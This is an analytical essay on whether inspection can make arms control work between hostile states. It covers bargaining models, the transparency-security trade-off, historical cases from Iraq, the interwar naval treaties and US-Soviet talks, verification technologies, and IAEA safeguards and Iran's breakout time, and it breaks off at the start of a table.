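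Trachtenberg supports his view of Russian and Chinese aims with officials' statements and military behaviour. Much of the behaviour he cites, such as arms build-ups and joint exercises, could come from fear as well as ambition, which is why Jervis warned against reading motives from behaviour alone. Still, if Trachtenberg is right about their aims, better inspection would not make an agreement with them work.

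Gray's paradox is hard to test because a sceptic can always reply that rivals who kept an agreement were not hostile enough to need it. The paradox also rests on an all-or-nothing view of the need for arms control, although states can want to defeat each other and want even more to avoid a nuclear war. Bauer accepts that the record is mixed but argues that arms control remains useful, partly because its uses have widened to include exchanges of information and other confidence-building measures.

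*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) gives a less absolute account. Each side weighs what it would gain from cooperation, chiefly lower military costs and a smaller risk of war, against what it would have to concede. Concessions are more painful between hostile states, but cooperation is also worth more to them when the danger is greater. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made that danger real to leaders on both sides of the Cold War. Weisiger argues that nothing comparable has happened recently, and that the same concern becomes harder to create the longer nuclear weapons go unused.

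Bargaining makes agreement even harder, because a government that seems eager for limits may face demands for concessions on other issues. American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for an arms agreement, while a Russian official who favoured limits would have to overcome colleagues who wanted to save them as a bargaining chip. These obstacles do not make agreement between enemies impossible, contrary to what Gray's paradox implies. But a more modest version of his argument holds up, and even supporters of inspection accept it. War on the Rocks concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

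### Why compliance reveals little about later aims

Jervis conceded that inspection cannot show what a state will want later, and the sceptics give this point much more weight than he did. Inspectors can count missiles, weigh uranium and watch factory gates, but a state that intends to comply only until it is strong enough to do without the agreement will pass these checks just as a peaceful state will.

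Suppose state A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is peaceful and a 40 per cent chance that it is patient. For now the limits suit B whichever it is. A peaceful B always complies, and a patient B complies in any given year with a probability of 98 per cent, because it is only occasionally tempted to move early. Inspectors would catch any violation, and for ten years they find none. The chance that a patient B would produce such a record is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. By Bayes's rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence, the probability that B is peaceful is now

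0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.82) ≈ 0.65

Ten years of perfect inspection have raised A's estimate from 60 to 65 per cent. If a patient B never cheated early, the estimate would not have moved. A single clean report moved A's estimate much further in the earlier example, because the alternative there was a state that was already cheating. Inspection is much better at exposing current cheating than at revealing what a compliant state plans to do later.

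Now suppose that in the eleventh year the limits start to hurt B, perhaps because a new weapon would give it a decisive advantage. The probability that B still complies is 90 per cent if it is peaceful and only 20 per cent if it is patient. If B complies, A's estimate that it is peaceful rises from 65 to about 89 per cent, so A learns more from this one year than from the ten easy years before it. But A can't choose when such a year comes, and if B is patient, A may find out too late.

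The example makes A's task easier than it might be, because it assumes that B has settled aims for A to discover. Even historians can find aims hard to establish. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and there was soon no doubt about what they were. But Jervis shows that the motive for sending them looks defensive or offensive depending on how far back one traces it. At first glance, Nikita Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, which seems defensive. Later research indicates that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which seems offensive. Yet he probably wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to support East Germany, which seems defensive again.

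Aims can also change quickly. SIPRI says that a problem in monitoring technology, once solved, stays solved, but détente can turn into confrontation "almost overnight".

These points weaken the case for reassurance more than the case for warning, because warning doesn't require A to know B's aims. But early warning may not be enough if A already knows that B is about to become much stronger.

### Why a state may attack even when it can see everything

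War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail. Each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. Inspection may help with this. They may also fail when neither has secrets, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different causes of war to the same source, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

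Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing the income from a territory, which is worth 100 this decade and 100 the next. The winner of a war now would take all 200, while the winner of a war later would take only the second 100. Either war would cost each side 10. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but B is growing fast, and A's chance later would be only 10 per cent. Both states know all of this.

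- If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole 100 for this decade. In the next decade B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it won't let A keep more than 20. A can therefore hope for 120 at most.

A does better by attacking, although war is wasteful. War leaves A with 130 and B with 50 on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave A 140 and B 60. To get 140, A would have to take everything in this decade and another 40 in the next. But in the next decade, B would be entitled to only 60 under the deal and could expect 80 by fighting. B would promise today not to fight, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

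More information would not help A. Inspection might even lead A to attack sooner if it showed that B was growing faster than A had thought.

The problem disappears if the shift is small enough. If A expected to have a 50 per cent chance of winning in the next decade, it could count on at least 40 then, because it could expect that much from fighting. Adding the 100 now, A would get at least 140 by waiting, which is better than attacking.

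The same reasoning can make a state refuse an arms agreement. Suppose A's lead depends on a weapon that B asks it to scrap now, in exchange for B's restraint later. If scrapping it would cut A's chance of winning from 70 to 10 per cent, A will refuse. Inspectors could confirm at every stage that B was keeping its promise, but they could not make B keep it once A was weak. Splitting the bargain into small steps would help if no single step shifted the balance much.

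Verified limits can also help when weapons cause the shift. If B is rising because it is building missiles, a cap on missiles could keep A's later chance of winning at 50 per cent. Inspectors might then detect a breakout while A was still strong enough to stop it. A would still have to act on their report, so Iklé's question still applies. If B is rising because of its population, its industry or a technology that the treaty doesn't cover, inspectors may have no violation to report while A's position gets steadily worse.

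### Showing peaceful aims

A peaceful state can prove itself before a hard year comes by doing something that a patient or aggressive state would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models such costly signals and finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

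Suppose a peaceful state values lasting cooperation at 10, while an aggressive one expects to gain only 6 by persuading its rival to lower its guard and then exploiting it. Either state would make a concession that meant giving up 2, so the rival would learn nothing from it. A concession that meant giving up 8 would be convincing, because only the peaceful state would make it. But if the aggressive state expects to gain 12, it will make any concession that the peaceful state would, and the rival cannot tell them apart by any signal. By the same logic, a rival learns little about a state's aims from its acceptance of routine inspection if an aggressor would accept it just as easily. Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

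Realists hold that states must look after their own security, and many infer that states should compete for military advantage. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, answered that competition is dangerous too, because a state may lose the arms race or frighten its rival into becoming more aggressive. He concluded that restraint can be safer, and that choosing defensive weapons over offensive ones can give others evidence of a state's motives.

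Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that defensive realists make it sound too easy for states to show that their aims are peaceful. The actions that best demonstrate peaceful aims, such as giving up the forces needed for an attack, often leave a state more vulnerable if its rival is aggressive. Even when defence is easier than attack and the two require different weapons, Montgomery argues, buying defensive weapons reveals little, because aggressive states also have reason to buy them. A peaceful state would have to make very large concessions to stand out. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If he is right, opportunities for safe reassurance are probably uncommon.

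Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, looks for such opportunities in domestic politics instead of military technology, arguing that political change within a state can open the way to agreements between adversaries. This is a useful answer to Gray, because two states too hostile to agree under one set of leaders may be able to agree under the next.

Even Dodge's evidence gives this some support. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Dodge credits political change in Moscow, not American pressure. She thinks the case shows how little enforcement achieves. But the treaty and the American complaint were already in place when a Soviet government willing to admit the violation came to power. Still, waiting for such a government is a poor way to deal with an urgent threat, and domestic change can just as easily bring a more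 dangerous government.

The replies are strongest against Gray's claim that enemies cannot make useful agreements. They don't show that compliance is evidence of a state's later aims when complying requires little sacrifice, and they offer little to a state whose rival is growing stronger by means that no treaty limits. Iklé's objection is the hardest to answer, because even a state that relies only on warning, without trying to know its rival's aims, must be willing to act when warned.

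## The case that inspection exposes too much

Even a government that would punish every violation needs its rival to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspection, or accept only a weak form of it, because inspectors would learn too much.

The two political scientists begin by objecting to the usual explanation, that states arm because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Secrecy about weapons is largely a choice. A state can't let others inspect its resolve, but it can let them inspect its factories and bases. If it opened enough of them, the other side would detect cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other, even if one of them was aggressive. Fear of cheating therefore explains why states want inspection, but not why they so often go without it.

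Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of what they call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also see its guard posts, its radars and the condition of its other weapons, and that knowledge would help an attacker.

### A deal without inspectors

In their model, state A watches state B, which may arm, though the results are similar when both can arm. In each period the two states divide something worth 1, such as the income from a disputed territory. A either makes B an offer or starts a conflict, which could be a war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can also pay to arm, with some chance of success. Once B has armed, A has to offer it more.

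Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. A already expects B to arm, but B still keeps inspectors out because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

Under a deal, A gives B better terms and B does not arm. If A catches B arming, the better terms end. Suppose A relies only on its own spies and satellites. By Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2, a deal is then possible if and only if

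δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the discount factor, written as d in the repeated game earlier.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt by its own means.
- S is the surplus, the amount the two states gain together by avoiding arming and conflict.
- k is what one period's attempt costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses before then, so W − V is its gain from arming.

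The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because B then reveals its new strength in order to demand more. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, S is 1 and the gain from arming, W − V, is 6, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.44, so A must detect at least 43 per cent of attempts. If the gain is 3 instead, 10 per cent is enough. If the gain stays at 6 but the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.15, A must detect 75 per cent. A must watch most closely where arming is quick or decisive, which agrees with Wiesner's curve.

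### When inspection helps the inspector fight

If A's own intelligence falls short, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection had no effect on either side's prospects in a conflict, some deal would always be possible, even when B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would respond just as slowly without a deal, so a deal would leave it no worse off.

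This result depends on their assumption that periods are short, so that B can do little before A can react. If the chance of success in one period were 0.2, no inspection could deter B, because the right side of the inequality would be 0.98 and the left side would be only 0.9 even if detection were certain. The result also requires A to respond to a treaty violation as readily as to ordinary arming, which Iklé doubted.

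Now suppose that what inspectors learn also helps A fight. At a discount factor of 0.9, the disputed income is worth 10 in total. Assume that a conflict now would be worth 7 to A and 2 to B, and would destroy the remaining 1. Assume also that a conflict after B has armed would be worth 8 to B. These values give the surplus of 1 and the gain of 6 used above.

An agreement with inspectors has to leave A at least as well off as it would be if it used their information to attack. It must also leave B at least as well off as it would be if it expelled them and armed, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9(0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2), or 2.24. Coe and Vaynman's second condition is that both claims must fit within the total:

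1 + 0.9 × (A's value from conflict while B is open) + 2.24 ≤ 10

A's value from conflict can therefore rise from 7 to about 7.5 before A would rather attack than keep the deal. The amount of inspection this allows depends on how much each visit reveals. In the table, A can detect 20 per cent of attempts without help, and B loses whatever A gains in a conflict.

| A's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow |
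|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 37% |

Any level from 46 to 71 per cent works in the first row, but no level of access works in the second, even though both states would prefer a deal to conflict. The detection needed is above 43 per cent in both rows because inspection has weakened B, which gives B more to gain from arming.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where the banned activity is next to other secrets. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, and inspectors can visit them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do quickly on any of many military bases, so checking for it would mean inspecting those bases.

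### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM tried to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States did not believe it and invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

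American intelligence could not settle the question alone. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme was discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected during a family quarrel. According to Coe and Vaynman, American analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons relied almost entirely on presumption. They did not expect to find much direct evidence because Iraq was good at hiding things.

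Thorough inspection would have endangered Saddam himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. On captured tapes cited in research by Gregory Koblentz, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

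The tapes are strong evidence that the trade-off influenced Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent. Washington was already trying to remove Saddam, and might have rejected any deal that kept him in power. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have proved Iraq's disarmament because the Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion. But that group worked in a country under American occupation, so its success is little evidence of how much access a surviving government could have allowed.

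### The great powers between the wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the great powers' large warships and restrained their construction until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspection. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies couldn't detect a small excess of tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a large one would soon become known.

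The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army. Inspectors could probably have checked such limits. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had worked. France insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

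British records show why. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against Germany, and in 1933 ministers feared that inspection would show France that the promise was worthless. They were afraid of losing an ally's confidence, whereas the danger in the model is that the inspecting state will use what it learns to attack or build up its own arms. The American fear that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines fits the model better.

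Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American papers they read for a rival explanation, that governments chose to limit the weapons they considered offensive. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive, and the conferences never agreed on definitions.

They also suggest that the powers could have avoided the trade-off by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any vehicle factory would then have been a clear violation, as any national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, so spies could have enforced the ban without inspectors. But no government would have given up cars and lorries to make verification easier.

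### Washington and Moscow

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA estimated what each side would learn if inspectors counted the other's forces. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes the agency's conclusion that the more thorough the inspection, the less the Soviet Union could hide and the more the United States would disclose. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, but thought the United States would learn more about general conditions because Soviet society was so closed. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

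In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences on each side, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own production plants either. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 by relying on satellites. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes in 1964 and 1972 to improved satellite surveillance.

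*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same two cases differently. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and pads for military missiles and civilian space flights. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The Soviet Union was also behind in numbers in 1964, which gave it a simpler reason to refuse a freeze. All these conditions changed before 1972, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered most.

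The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better test because it included inspectors. These missiles were small, and their crews could move them at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights, perhaps even to visit a factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. The final treaty gave inspectors access to declared sites and the gates of one missile factory on each side.

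Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to think that the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment, and that inspection would do little to change the balance of power.

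This episode also raises a doubt about the theory. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said, but in 1986 the Soviet leaders decided that their own officials had been exaggerating. Some earlier refusals may have had equally weak grounds. We have no independent measure of how much a given inspection would have weakened a state in war, so it is hard to tell whether a state that refused one faced a real danger or was making an excuse.

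### How much of the world's arming this explains

Coe and Vaynman write that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of global arming in the past two centuries. They calculated the figure from a standard dataset on national military capabilities and adjusted it for inflation, but they publish no breakdown by arms race or year, so readers cannot tell how much comes from the Cold War alone.

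Even if the figure is right, it measures total spending in races where the trade-off sometimes arose, which is much more than the spending the trade-off caused. Suppose that better agreements would have cut spending in those races by a quarter, and that the trade-off prevented half of those savings. The trade-off would then account for 5 per cent of the world's arming. A few very large spenders can also produce a high percentage even if the problem is uncommon among other rivals. Coe and Vaynman themselves infer, more cautiously, that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms. Their cases make that plausible, but they chose three settings for variety and did not sample from all the rivalries in which states might have agreed.

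### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

Vaynman and Volpe study a broader set of 24 weapons technologies. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gives 29 cases. Almost all of the technologies have civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe ask what kind of civilian use makes agreement difficult.

How closely inspectors must look depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one. How deeply a technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy affects what else inspectors will see. A visit to check for armed drones could reveal the weak points of unarmed military drones and the trade secrets of commercial ones.

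| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on spying or restricted visits. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need close inspection and can often tolerate it. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Agreements nearly always fail. |

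The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while the United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about other American space systems.

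Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from other activities, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

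Vaynman and Volpe themselves coded the technologies, and with only five cases in the dead zone and two in the easiest group, coding a few technologies differently could change the pattern. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception in the dead zone, though they count it as partial support because it has no effective verification. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

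### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether improved sensors would solve the problem depends largely on whether they need the other state's permission.

Checking compliance with satellite pictures exposes nothing new, because a state photographs its rival's bases with or without a treaty. Better satellites therefore make agreements easier. A government can also publish commercial satellite images without revealing its own intelligence methods, which would help with Iklé's problem of persuading a sceptical public and doubtful allies that a violation took place.

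When a state places a sensor inside a rival's territory, the rival must believe that it records only what the treaty allows. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. The host can fix a camera's direction and resolution in advance. It can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate his notes, but it can't stop him from turning his head or remembering what he saw. A drone is even harder to limit, because it can change course and collect a lot of information quickly. Its owner could reassure the host by explaining exactly how the drone works, but that would reveal the owner's own military secrets.

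AI makes it harder for the host to know what to hide. A detail that looks harmless to an inspector may become valuable when software combines it with thousands of satellite images and intercepted messages. States can also use AI to fake images or disguise weapons from an adversary's software, which would increase the need for on-site inspectors. Vaynman therefore expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. This is a forecast, since she found no explicit use of AI in existing monitoring regimes.

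### Showing inspectors less

The practical replies all try to get more proof of compliance from each secret a state reveals. They would move a pair of states from the second row to the first in the table of detection levels above.

Managed access restricts where inspectors go, when they go and what they see. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the timing and location of inspections, and the 1987 missile treaty ended them after a set period. Such restrictions have made agreements acceptable to suspicious governments, but they also leave more room to cheat. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations of the 1987 treaty.

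Another approach is to use an instrument instead of a human inspector. At the Soviet missile factory, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage and left the plant in closed canisters. Coe and Vaynman describe how American engineers built CargoScan, an X-ray scanner that could tell the missiles apart by the size of the second stage without anyone opening the canister. It went into service at the factory gate, so its record is evidence from an actual treaty between rivals. The Soviet side later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. The two governments argued about how much the scanner revealed, even though the measurement was narrow and well understood.

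An information barrier hides even more. A sealed unit measures the warhead in full but displays only a yes or a no. The host must be confident that the unit doesn't store or transmit the rest of the measurement, and the inspector must be confident that it doesn't display a yes for every object, so each has a reason to distrust a unit that the other built.

Zero-knowledge methods are designed to confirm that two objects are the same without revealing what either is like, because the secret is never measured in readable form. In one version, a beam passes through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce counts of 30, 70 and 50. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 70, 30 and 50, so a genuine warhead brings every total to 100 and the inspector learns nothing about its design.

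The inspector asks for two loaded sets of detectors and randomly assigns one to a warhead known to be genuine and the other to the object under test. A host that wants to pass off a fake has to load one set differently to match it. Half the time, the inspector will put that set behind the genuine warhead and get uneven totals. Over five separate tests, the host would have a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection. But the inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly genuine, and the host may be the only one who can supply it.

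In 2021, Vaynman described information barriers and zero-knowledge methods for warheads as research and development, so they lack a record of treaty use like CargoScan's. Experiments can still help before a treaty exists. Egel and Vaynman recall in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that joint American and Soviet experiments on monitoring nuclear tests led both governments to revise their views of what the instruments could do.

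Another proposal is to have a third party such as the IAEA carry out the inspections, with access to everything, and report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to find violations and keep secrets, but the CIA infiltrated UNSCOM, which was also a third party.

None of these methods helps when the information inspectors must check is itself secret. For example, a state that lists its missile bases for inspection also gives its rival a list of targets, unless satellites have already found the bases.

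## How much warning inspection gives: nuclear safeguards and Iran

Whatever inspection costs the state that admits the inspectors, it offers the other side warning, and warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. A simple subtraction gives the time that matters:

useful warning = time the violator needs − delay in detection − time needed to respond

Suppose that state B would need 12 months from breaking an agreement to having a weapon it could use. Inspectors find the violation after one month. State A then needs six months to respond: one to check the evidence, two to win over its allies and three for sanctions to hurt. A has 12 − 1 − 6 = 5 months of useful warning, so it can start late, or try something else if its first response fails.

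| Time B needs | Delay in detection | Time A needs to respond | Useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | −3 months |
| 4 months | none | 6 months | −2 months |

Delay in detection matters here because it uses up time that A needs to respond, whereas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it mattered because the cheat profited every month. Once B needs only four months, even instant detection leaves A two months short. A would gain more by preparing its response in advance, or by limiting what B may own before it cheats, so that cheating takes longer.

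### The IAEA's timetable

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is "highly enriched", meaning that the share is 20 per cent or more, and 75 kilograms if the share is lower.

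Conversion time is how long a state would take to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also lists timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity of material.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
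| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply to states for which the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared material and activities. Inspectors can visit less often elsewhere.

In the first two rows, the goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took highly enriched uranium in compound form the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts one to three weeks before the next inspection. The timetable also leaves no time for a response. However, the conversion times are close to a worst case, because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to move the material and assemble the bomb. The IAEA also relies on deterrence, since a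 state that plans to cheat cannot be sure of finishing before it is detected.

An inspection held on schedule can still miss a theft. When the IAEA plans how many items to measure, it aims for either a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of detection. If a state began to cheat just after a monthly check, and each later check had the same independent chance of catching it, detection would take an average of 1.1 months at 90 per cent and five months at 20 per cent. More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5 per cent in its statistical tests. At 5 per cent, an honest plant tested every month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and somebody would have to investigate each alarm before calling it a violation.

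### Enough material and a usable weapon

Officials usually use Iran's "breakout time" to mean the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran would still have to build a working device and, to threaten a distant country, fit it to a missile. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to produce a weapon. In June 2025 CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years away from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choice. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the longer one includes delivery.

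The estimate to use in the subtraction depends on the planned response. A government that intends to bomb the enrichment plants can count only the first stage, because it has to act before the uranium leaves them. A few dozen kilograms are easy to hide. A government that would respond by strengthening its defences can count the second stage too, but it may learn nothing more during those additional months. Inspectors see much less of that stage, since a state can work on a bomb at almost any military base.

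None of these estimates is a forecast of what Iran would do. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time was then two or three months, and wanted limits that would lengthen it to about a year for at least ten years.

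The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, or the equivalent in other forms. It could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. The permitted gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. If Iran broke out, it would still have to do nearly all of the enrichment, with few centrifuges.

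Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant at Natanz, and instruments there measured enrichment continuously. They also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would make it harder to equip a secret plant. Iran agreed to apply the additional protocol, which let inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, the parties had 24 days to settle the dispute. All this was inexpensive, as the IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the agreement and applying the protocol at €10.4 million a year.

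If Iran had begun to break out at a declared plant, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, leaving other governments more than 11 months to respond. That was easily enough time to restore the old sanctions, which a participating state could have done 30 days after making a formal complaint under the United Nations resolution that endorsed the agreement. The estimate assumed that Iran had no large hidden plant, which inspectors at Natanz could not prove by themselves.

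The year of warning was also temporary. Obama said in April 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero in years 13 to 15 of the agreement, when Iran could run better centrifuges.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. The next day Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, as the agency had regularly reported.

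Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. He also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and cited documents that Israel had taken from Tehran about Iran's past work on weapons. Better inspection might have resolved the complaint about military sites, but not the first two objections, which concerned what Iran might do after the limits ended and behaviour that the agreement had never restricted. Inspectors could establish that Iran was complying, but a new American president could still withdraw from his predecessor's agreement.

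Inspection also could not keep Iran within the limits. Iran observed the main ones for about a year after the American withdrawal, then abandoned them in stages. It exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment in July 2019, began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, and reached 60 per cent that April. Iran announced most of these steps itself, and inspectors measured the results. In February 2026, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still blamed the American withdrawal, saying that it "dealt a profound blow to trust", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). The editorial, which is strongly hostile to Iran, replies that Iran didn't have to respond by accumulating so much highly enriched uranium. On either account, inspectors could not have changed what happened by finding more.

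Estimates of Iran's breakout time shrank as its stock of enriched uranium grew. Antony Blinken, about to become secretary of state, told the Senate in January 2021 that public reports put the time at three or four months. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that it was about 12 days. In July 2024 Blinken said it was one or two weeks. The last column of the table below allows a week to detect a breakout and 30 days to restore United Nations sanctions.

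| Date | Estimated time to material for one bomb | Useful warning |
|---|---|---|
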